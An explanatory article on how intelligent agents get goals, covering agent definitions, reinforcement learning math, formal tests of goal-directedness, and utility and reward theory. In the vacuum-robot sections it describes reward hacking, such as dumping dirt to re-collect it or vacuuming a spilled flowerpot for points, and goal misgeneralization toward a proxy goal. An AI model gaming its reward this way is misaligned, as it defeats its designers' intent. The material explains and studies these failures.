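# Intelligent agents and their goals: what is specified, what reward and punishment induce, and why the two can differ

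## Agents, goals and learning from reward

An intelligent agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. The term covers chess programs, robot vacuum cleaners, language models that operate a web browser and, on most definitions, human beings. An artificial agent can get its goal in two ways. Its designers can write the goal into the system, for instance as a destination for a navigation program or as a formula that scores outcomes. Or they can train the system by rewarding some behaviours and punishing others. In that case nobody writes down what the finished agent pursues, and the designers have to find out by watching it.

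In practice the routes overlap. Designers who train by reward usually write a formula for the rewards, but that formula may not be the agent's goal. The designers' intentions, the formula they wrote, the rewards the learner received in training and the trained system's behavior are separate things. The terms for distinguishing them come from textbook artificial intelligence and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents through reward.

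### Perceiving and acting

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors, while a program's input and output may be only strings of bits. A percept is what the agent takes in through its sensors at one instant. After each percept, the agent selects an action, which may change the environment, and then receives the next percept. The agent's choice can depend only on its complete history of percepts, called the percept sequence, and on any knowledge its designers built in.

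The definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, which displays 4 when given 2 + 2. In a later edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig concede that treating a calculator as an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. Researchers still disagree about which systems count as agents.

A table listing the action that follows every possible percept sequence completely describes an agent's behaviour. Russell and Norvig call this mapping the agent function. The agent program is the code, running on a physical machine, that produces the actions. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it occupies and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. A program for it fits in three lines: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if in A, move right; otherwise, if in B, move left.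 The table this program implements is far larger, with 4 rows for percept sequences of length one, 16 for length two and 64 for length three. By the tenth step, it has about 1.4 million rows in total. For chess, *Intelligent Agents* gives a minimum of 10^150 rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Such tables are a good way to think about testing, although nobody builds serious agents out of them. Someone who observes an agent from outside fills in some of its rows, but the rows for untried situations stay blank. Two programs can agree on every row a tester has checked and disagree on the rest.

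In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has perceived to its next action. In current systems the policy is often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

### Why the measure of success lies outside the agent

Russell and Norvig judge whether one table is better than another by a performance measure, a standard that scores what happens in the environment as the agent acts. They define a rational agent as one that selects, for each percept sequence, the action with the highest expected score, given the evidence in that sequence and the agent's built-in knowledge. A pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner still acted rationally, because the definition uses the expected score rather than the actual one.

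An outside observer measures an agent's success by scoring states of the environment. In 1995 Russell and Norvig considered asking the agent how happy it was with its performance, but rejected the idea because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* argues more sharply that if success depended on the agent's opinion of itself, an agent could achieve perfect rationality simply by believing that it had done perfectly.

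They also leave the measure out of their skeleton agent program because, they argue, an agent can often score well without explicit knowledge of it. Their example, a calculator's square-root routine, is slightly odd, since the routine stops when the square of its answer is within a tiny margin of the input, which is very nearly the measure itself. The vacuum program is a better example because it can keep a floor clean even though none of its three lines refers to a clean floor.

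A designer still has to choose the measure and can easily choose a bad one. Suppose the designer scores the vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A rational agent can then raise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig remark in a footnote that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that weighing the dirt is easier. In the later edition they instead award a point for each clean square at each time step, and they advise designers to score what they want in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave.

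Under that revised measure, with a lifetime of 1,000 steps and squares that stay clean once cleaned, the three-line program is rational because no other agent has a higher expected score. If each move incurs a one-point penalty, the same program is no longer rational, because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean. Rationality in this sense is always relative to a measure that comes from outside the agent. It is harder to say whether any single score can capture what a designer wants.

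### Five kinds of agent and where each keeps its goal

The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes four basic agent designs, and a designer can convert any of them into a fifth, the learning agent. Its running example is an automated taxi.

A simple reflex agent responds only to its current percept, using rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". The agent itself contains no goal. Its designers wanted to avoid collisions and decided in advance which actions would do so, so the goal is only implicit in the rules they chose. A model-based reflex agent also has memory, which it uses to maintain an estimate of the parts of the world it cannot currently see, such as a car in the next lane. It updates this estimate using a model of how traffic moves and what its own actions do, but it still acts by rule, and the goal remains implicit.

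A goal-based agent stores its goal separately, as a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination. The program predicts the results of its actions and picks ones that achieve the goal. This makes the agent flexible. A new address alone can change what the taxi does at every junction, whereas a reflex taxi would need new rules.

A goal of this sort only divides situations into achieved and not achieved, which is too coarse when one route is faster and another safer. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a shortcut has a 90% chance of a quick arrival, with utility 10, and a 10% chance of an accident, with utility −50. Its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4, so a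 slow road with a certain utility of 6 is the better choice. Russell and Norvig call the utility function an internalization of the performance measure. They say that an agent that maximizes its utility is rational by the external measure if the two agree, though the agent's design does not guarantee that agreement.

The learning agent has four components. The performance element takes in percepts and selects actions, and is what the other designs treated as the whole agent. A critic evaluates the results against a fixed performance standard, a learning element uses the critic's feedback to modify the performance element, and a problem generator proposes exploratory actions that may look poor in the short run but reveal something better. The critic is necessary because percepts don't include an evaluation. A chess program may detect that it has checkmated its opponent, but without a standard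 it has no basis for treating checkmate as good. When the taxi's violent manoeuvres shake its passengers, they leave no tip. The standard marks the missing tip as a loss, and the learning element can then make such manoeuvres rarer.

Russell and Norvig want the performance standard fixed and conceptually outside the agent, because the agent must not adjust it to fit its own behaviour. A learning agent's goal could therefore mean either this standard, which the designers chose, or whatever the performance element pursues after it has been modified, which nobody chose directly.

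### Turing's child machine

The idea of producing an agent in this way is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, and estimated how much work it would take to program a machine by hand to play it. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if none of their work had to be discarded. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it.

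Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments. Turing specified the machine so that a punishment signal makes the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur. He noted that these definitions don't assume the machine has feelings. He had already taught one such machine "a few things", but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

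Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, identify it as a machine from Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* and explain how it worked. The machine moves through a numbered set of states. In each state it performs a fixed action and then consults a table for a 0 or a 1, which determines the next state. Many entries in the table are blank at first. When the machine reaches a blank, it picks 0 or 1 at random and marks the entry as tentative. A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry permanent, including any that contributed nothing to the success. A pain signal erases all the tentative entries, and the machine picks at random again the next time it reaches those states. Pain therefore never sets the right entry, even when only one alternative is left.

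Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Turing therefore wanted additional, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language, and he expected these to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

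### Reward in symbols

Modern reinforcement learning expresses the same idea mathematically. At each step the environment is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives a number, the reward *r*. A punishment is a negative reward. Researchers call this setting a Markov decision process. If the agent sees only part of the state, as a robot in a house does, the process is partially observable, and a good policy may have to use earlier percepts as well as the current one.

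Since actions have delayed consequences, the learner's score is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the return. If a robot loses a point for each of two steps along a clean corridor and then gains 10 in a dirty kitchen, its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, which is positive even though the first two rewards are negative.

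Training then becomes a search for a policy with a high expected return. Policy-gradient methods conduct the search by adjusting the policy's parameters directly. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and θ for the parameters. The simplest rule of this family, which Ronald Williams named REINFORCE, is:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient term, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the log-probability of the action just taken. The rule moves the parameters in that direction if the return was positive and in the opposite direction if it was negative. The size of the move depends on the return and the step size α.

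The smallest case has one state, one decision and two actions, L and R. The policy keeps a number for each action, called its preference, and converts the preferences into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Both preferences start at 0, so each action starts with a probability of 50%. For a policy of this form, the gradient for the action taken is 1 minus its probability, and the gradient for every other action is the negative of its probability. Let the step size be 1.

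Suppose that the agent takes L and receives +1. The preference for L rises by 0.5 and the preference for R falls by 0.5, which brings the probability of L to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 73%. Now suppose that it takes R instead and receives −1. The gradient is +0.5 for R and −0.5 for L, the negative reward flips both signs, and the preferences end up exactly where they were in the first case. L again has a probability of 73%. With two actions, punishing the wrong one is as good as rewarding the right one. (In Turing's machine the pain signal would have put the choice back to 50%.)

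A third action, S, breaks the equivalence. All three now start at 33%.

| | L | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After rewarding L by +1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| After punishing R by −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

A reward for L raises its preference by two thirds and lowers each of the others by one third. A punishment for R lowers R by two thirds and raises L and S by one third each, because a punishment doesn't show which of the remaining actions is right. If S is also a mistake, punishing R has made S more likely. The difference between reward and punishment grows with the number of actions. With ten equally likely actions, one reward for L raises its probability from 10% to 23%, while one punishment for a different action raises L's probability to less than 11%. Punishment can still teach the right action by eliminating the wrong ones one at a time, but it needs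 many more signals, as in Turing's example of the poem.

In longer tasks, the rule repeats this update for each action, using the return that followed it. It therefore strengthens actions that contributed nothing to a good outcome along with those that did, much as Turing's pleasure signal fixed every tentative entry. Over many trials such accidents tend to average out, unless the irrelevant action accompanies success throughout training and so never precedes a bad outcome.

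The reward enters the update only as a multiplier. Afterwards the policy has different preferences, but it holds no record of the +1 or of why L earned it.

### One robot, four meanings of "goal"

Suppose a company trains a household vacuum robot by reward. The designers' **intended goal** is clean floors, no broken vases, and a robot that finishes on its charging dock. This goal is mostly unwritten, and the designers probably haven't thought it through in full.

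The **specified objective** is what an agent's designers write down. For example, *The Vacuum World*, a small simulation in the programming language Lisp, gives a robot 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up and deducts 1 point for each step and 1,000 points if it does not return home. A robot that collects 12 pieces in 80 steps and gets back scores 1,120. Under this formula, a piece of dirt is worth a detour of up to 99 steps, and eleven extra pieces can outweigh a failure to come home. The code counts the dirt inside the robot, which happens to prevent it from gaining points by dumping dirt and vacuuming it up again. In a real house, though, a robot would still gain points if it knocked over a flowerpot and vacuumed up the soil, and the formula has no penalty for breaking vases.

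The **reward signal** is the stream of numbers that the learner receives in training. A program can compute it from the true state of the world in a simulation, but in a real house the engineers would have to rely on something like a particle sensor in the intake and an electrical contact on the dock. If the particle sensor also fires when the brush rubs against a carpet fringe, the robot receives reward without cleaning, even though the written objective gives no points for rubbing against the fringe.

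The **induced goal** is the one the trained robot pursues, as its behaviour in new situations shows. Suppose that in every training house the dock stood beside the front door. Heading for the dock and heading for the front door would earn identical rewards, so the rewards could not favour either policy. The front door is then a proxy, something that accompanies the intended goal in training but may not do so later. Now suppose the robot is in a new house with the dock in the kitchen. If it drives efficiently to the front door and stops there, its induced goal differs from the intended one, even if the objective was well written and every sensor worked.

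Researchers call this last failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. The flowerpot and the carpet fringe are cases of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which an agent obtains high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A better formula or sensor would fix those two problems, but fixing the front-door failure requires training the robot in different houses.

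Turing came close to describing the front-door problem in 1950. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought there were probably very many solutions. He saw this as a reason to put a random element into the search. It also means that the teacher cannot tell which solution the machine has found just from being satisfied with its behaviour.

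## What makes a system an agent with a goal

Saying that a vacuum robot has learned to pursue the front door instead of its dock assumes that the robot pursues goals at all. A sceptic could reply that it merely has a rule for turning its wheels. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to tell goal pursuit from mere behaviour, and they disagree even about simple machines. Good test cases are a thermostat that turns on a heater below 20 °C, a chess program, and a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text.

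### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose without looking inside the system. They considered only an object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and its input (any outside event that modifies it). The essay grew out of wartime work in which, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

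They call behaviour purposeful if it is directed at some final condition. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that is corrected along the way by signals about how far off that condition still is. Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback. A homing torpedo uses it, but a clock doesn't, because its hands aren't moving towards any final state, even though people built it for a purpose.

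The thermostat fits easily, since it runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. A language model receives no correction if it answers one question and stops, but it does if it edits a program, runs the tests and keeps editing until they pass. The chess program is harder to classify because it responds to each of its opponent's moves but has to rely on its own estimate of how far away checkmate is.

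Identifying a feedback loop also doesn't tell us which quantity is the goal. A thermostat turns the heater on or off according to the temperature at its sensor, which is normally close to the temperature of the room. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heater stays off while the room gets cold. Observers who agree on how the feedback loop works can still disagree about whether the thermostat was regulating the temperature of the room and the candle interfered, or was only ever regulating the temperature at its sensor.

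### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett focused on how people explain a system rather than on the system itself. They can predict its behaviour from its physical make-up, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the third approach the intentional stance, which is justified to the extent that it predicts behaviour well.

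*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws explain its motion better. By contrast, someone who knows chess but hasn't read a good chess program's code can still predict that it will save its threatened queen. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions.

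For a language model, the answer varies with the situation. "It is trying to fix the bug" may predict a coding model's next ten commands quite well, but the stance is little help in predicting how a model will continue a stranger's shopping list. The stance also can't distinguish between goals that predict the same behavior, such as reaching the dock and reaching the front door in the vacuum robot's training houses.

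### Working definitions

Computer scientists have mostly wanted a definition that separates agents from ordinary programs. *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system situated in and part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses in the future. The last condition excludes a payroll program, because its output normally has no effect on its later input. The definition also covers thermostats, which Franklin and Graesser accept.

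A chess program qualifies as an agent while it plays a game, because its moves affect the positions it will face later. The same code would not qualify if it analysed one position and shut down. Likewise, a language model qualifies when it operates a browser but not when it labels a single sentence. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends on how it is used. The definition's weak point is the phrase "its own agenda", because there is no test for whether a system has one.

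Other definitions also rely on goal-directedness without explaining it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes a weak and a stronger notion of agency that Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished in 1995. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and goal-directed initiative. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

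### The triviality problem

An obvious way to make "has a goal" precise is to say that a system has one if its behaviour maximizes some reward function. Unfortunately, all behaviour does. Let π be any deterministic policy, let *h* be the history of what the system has perceived and done, and define

R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π receives 1 at every step. No policy can receive more, so π is optimal, with a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …. A policy that departs from π in any situation it reaches loses at least one of those terms. If π sometimes picks at random, the reward function can give 1 for every action π might take.

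Grace (2021), discussing an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximizes a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point to the classic result that an even simpler function, a reward of zero everywhere, is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good.

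So a thermostat with crossed wires, a chess program that resigns on move one and a language model that repeats one word forever each perfectly maximize some reward function R. But we can't use this to predict their behavior, because we have to know a system's policy π before we can write down R.

The construction works because the reward depends directly on the action. If R can depend only on where the system ends up, and two buttons open the same door, then R cannot favour pressing the left button over the right one. This restriction rules out the tailor-made reward but still allows a reward that is always zero, so a useful definition needs a further condition.

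### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues add a rival explanation. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues more or less competently, and then ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable. If both start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all explanations of that kind. The average can give simpler explanations more weight, for example by halving the weight with each extra bit of description. A goal of the form "do exactly what I do" then gains nothing, because stating it takes as long as stating the rule.

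They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. In the device explanations, each move depended only on the previous move and what was in the cell ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each M, so a lower number means a better explanation.

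| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1. Taking the slow route to the blue balloon still counts as agency because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. In another trial, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The triangle looked like a device if agents had to keep a single goal, but like an agent if they could occasionally switch goals.

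The thermostat is still a borderline case under this test. The chess program should count as an agent, judging by what Orseau and colleagues say about AlphaGo, which plays the board game go. AlphaGo's policy network picks moves without any search, so it is purely reactive. But describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" is a short description. A language model is harder to classify, because the test requires a goal precise enough to give each possible output a probability, and "be helpful" isn't that precise.

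Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the weights given to the agent and device explanations. If the weights ignore computing time, a device description can include a general-purpose interpreter for agents by adding only a fixed length, which limits how far the agent explanation can outscore it. Penalizing computing time can instead make everything look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals, which works but seems a little arbitrary.

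*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two more objections. If a system has only a handful of possible behaviours, its rule is already so short that describing the system by a goal can't be shorter. The comparison also uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the method may wrongly class it as an agent.

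### Would the rule change if the world did?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the two probabilities swap and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It should also switch to going left if the cheese is still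 usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

A further experiment separates the goal from the means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

The trivial reward function fails this test because it rewards the action itself. The same policy stays optimal whatever the action causes, so a system can maximize the reward without adapting.

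A thermostat sends an "on" signal below 20 °C, which warms the room, and an "off" signal otherwise. If an electrician reverses the heater so that "on" cools the room, the thermostat still sends "on" at 18 °C. The room drops to 17 °C, and the thermostat sends "on" again. A better rule for the new wiring would be "on" above 20 °C and "off" below, but the thermostat has no way to switch to it, so on this definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have written a different rule if they had known about the new wiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

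Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy is usually frozen, so it won't change if its actions begin to have different effects. Training in the altered environment, however, would have produced a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, while the policy it produces generally is not. They take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. On this view, a trained robot that reliably drives to the front door of every new house would have no goal of its own. Calling the front door its induced goal is the weaker claim that its behaviour tracks that outcome when the situation changes.

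Only some chess programs pass this test. If the rules changed so that knights moved like bishops, a program that searches ahead would choose different moves as soon as someone updated its model of the rules, but a frozen network that maps positions directly to moves would choose the same moves as before.

Language models are also frozen after training, but a user can tell them about a change. Suppose a user tells a model that on this computer the "delete" command archives files and the "archive" command deletes them. If the model swaps the commands, one could say that it has adapted to the new consequences, or that its rule never changed and the message was another input.

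MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, argue that the causal test has a general weakness. The modeller must label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that places the cheese, and others as ordinary events, such as where the cheese is today, but the theory gives no rule for deciding which are which. They model essentially the same mouse in two ways, and the test finds an agent in only one of the models.

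Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals also depends on assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. Outside those assumptions, the procedure can make mistakes. For example, it merges a human and a robot into one agent when they share the same utility.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Like Dennett, they ask how well a goal predicts behaviour. They first need to know what behaviour a goal predicts, without assuming that the system is any good at achieving it. For a single decision they use a family of policies

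π_β(a) ∝ exp(β · expected utility of a).

With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy gets closer to optimal. Each member of the family is the most random policy that reaches its level of expected utility, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)],

where *n* is the number of available actions. In words, it is how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than blind guessing does. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

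Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting member of the family also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It predicts the mouse's choices with an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

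Any system scores zero for a utility function that its actions can't influence. The zero reward function also scores zero, since it predicts a system's actions no better than assuming they are random. MEG avoids triviality by letting the modeller restrict the utility function to particular variables, such as the location of the cheese, and leave out the actions themselves.

If each of the thermostat's signals is the single best one for keeping the room near 20 °C, it scores 0.69 per reading, the most that a choice between two options allows. A chess program with 30 legal moves can score up to log 30, or 3.4, per move. But over 1,000 readings the thermostat reaches 690, while the chess program can't exceed about 136 in a game of 40 moves. The score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, and a long record of simple behaviour can contain a lot of evidence, so the higher total doesn't mean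 that the thermostat is five times as much of an agent.

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff, wind and a rewarded goal region, which they enlarged from one square to four. The score for the reward function they had written fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since a larger target is easier to hit by accident. They also used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and the score for that function stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the specified reward, for which it was optimal.

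MEG provides no way to choose which variables to measure. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little. If the variables leave out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations sampled, so two goals that coincide in all of them get the same score.

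Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure of goal-directedness that was easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. They tested the measure in toy environments.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Each of these proposals leaves a choice to the observer, whether of the weights on explanations, the labels on variables or what to measure. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice. The boundary of a person with a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables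 the model contains. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be said to have the goal of doing so, unless some further principle excludes such goals. Whether a fixed policy adapts depends on whether any change in output is enough or the rule that produces the output must change.

They call the whole set of choices a reference frame and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work.

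The best reply, I think most physicists would recognize, is that depending on a frame doesn't make an answer arbitrary.

Speed also depends on a frame, but observers who agree on the frame will agree on the speed, and they can convert it from one frame to another. Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues mention that a rock could have the goal of convincing onlookers that it is a rock, but supposing this doesn't help anyone predict anything. They suggest that predictive power, in Dennett's spirit, could be a principle for choosing frames, though they leave open which principles are defensible.

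The reply works best when a practical question already determines the system's boundary and the variables that matter. A company that wants to know whether its robot heads for the dock or the front door has chosen both, and anyone who tests the robot in a new house will get the same answer. The reply works less well when nobody knows which variables matter.

### Measurements on language models

With language models, researchers often avoid that difficulty by stating the goal in the prompt and checking how far the model pursues it. A model may fail only because it lacks the ability, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a given goal. For example, a model is not fully goal-directed if it can measure blocks accurately when asked to, but doesn't measure them when the task is to build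 the tallest possible tower. Across four main tasks, most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed in this sense. The tests covered only goals given by a user, so they can't show whether a model has some other goal that nobody mentioned.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and its network's activations. It compares the agent's actions with an optimal policy, then changes the environment and adds tasks with several goals to see whether goal-directed behaviour persists. It also uses probes, which are small models trained to read information from the activations. Probes could help when behaviour fits several goals equally well, but finding information about a goal inside a network doesn't by itself prove that the network uses it to choose actions.

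Models' written descriptions of their plans are weaker evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 saved turn summaries from language models playing the conquest game Risk. Gemini referred explicitly to the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini's share rose from 39.8% when it held fewer than ten territories to 100% when it held twenty or more.

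Turns with such language gained 5.2 territories on average, and turns without it gained 4.1. That comparison pools all the models, so the difference may partly reflect Gemini's play in general, or the fact that Gemini mentioned the objective most when it was already winning. A chess program can pursue checkmate without writing about it, and a language model can write about victory because plans in its training text usually mention it. An experimenter could test whether the stated objective guides the moves by changing the victory condition and checking whether the moves change too.

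## Writing a goal as a utility or reward function

Designers who write down an agent's goal, rather than inferring it from behaviour, have to express it formally, usually as a goal state, a utility function or a reward function. These differ in what they can express, and small mistakes in them can have large effects.

### Goal states

A goal-based agent can pass its goal state to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal state. For a vacuum robot, the goal state might be "every square clean and the robot on its dock". Anyone who reads the program can see what the goal state includes and what the designers left out. For example, if it doesn't require a vase in the room to stay intact, a plan that breaks the vase can still count as a success.

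A goal state also treats all failures alike. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a textbook grid of four squares by three, with a goal square and a square that is on fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour but doesn't distinguish between walking into the fire and standing still at the start. That difference matters when actions can go wrong. In the paper's version of the grid, the agent slips sideways 35% of the time, so it can end up in the fire even when it is heading for the goal.

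### Utility functions

A utility function can rank one failure above another, but it isn't obvious that one number per outcome is enough to represent what somebody wants. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that it is enough exactly when the person's preferences meet four conditions. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain most of the conditions with food:

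- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana is allowed, but having no view is not.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- *Independence.* Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a flip of the same coin between a banana and chocolate.
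- *Continuity.* If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, then at some odds a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which is arbitrary, as it is for temperature scales.

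Continuity also gives a way to find the numbers. Suppose the owner of a vacuum robot gives a clean floor with an intact vase a utility of 1, and a broken vase a utility of 0. If the owner is indifferent between a dirty floor for certain and a gamble with a 98% chance of the best outcome and a 2% chance of a broken vase, the dirty floor has a utility of 0.98. If a cleaning run has a 3% chance of breaking the vase and otherwise succeeds, its expected utility is 0.97, so the robot should leave the floor dirty.

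### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning needs numbers during the task as well as a score at the end. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time.

Bowling and colleagues examine which goals a reward function can capture. They represent a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between probability distributions over histories. Each policy produces such a distribution in a given environment, so the preference also ranks policies. A reward function captures the goal only if it ranks all the policies in the same order, so it can fail even if it agrees on the best policy.

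A goal that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions can be written as a reward if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The conditions guarantee a utility for every history, and the designers can set each step's reward to the amount by which that step changed the utility. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing them may require a complete memory of the past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action or, in Bowling and colleagues' version, on the latest observation and action.

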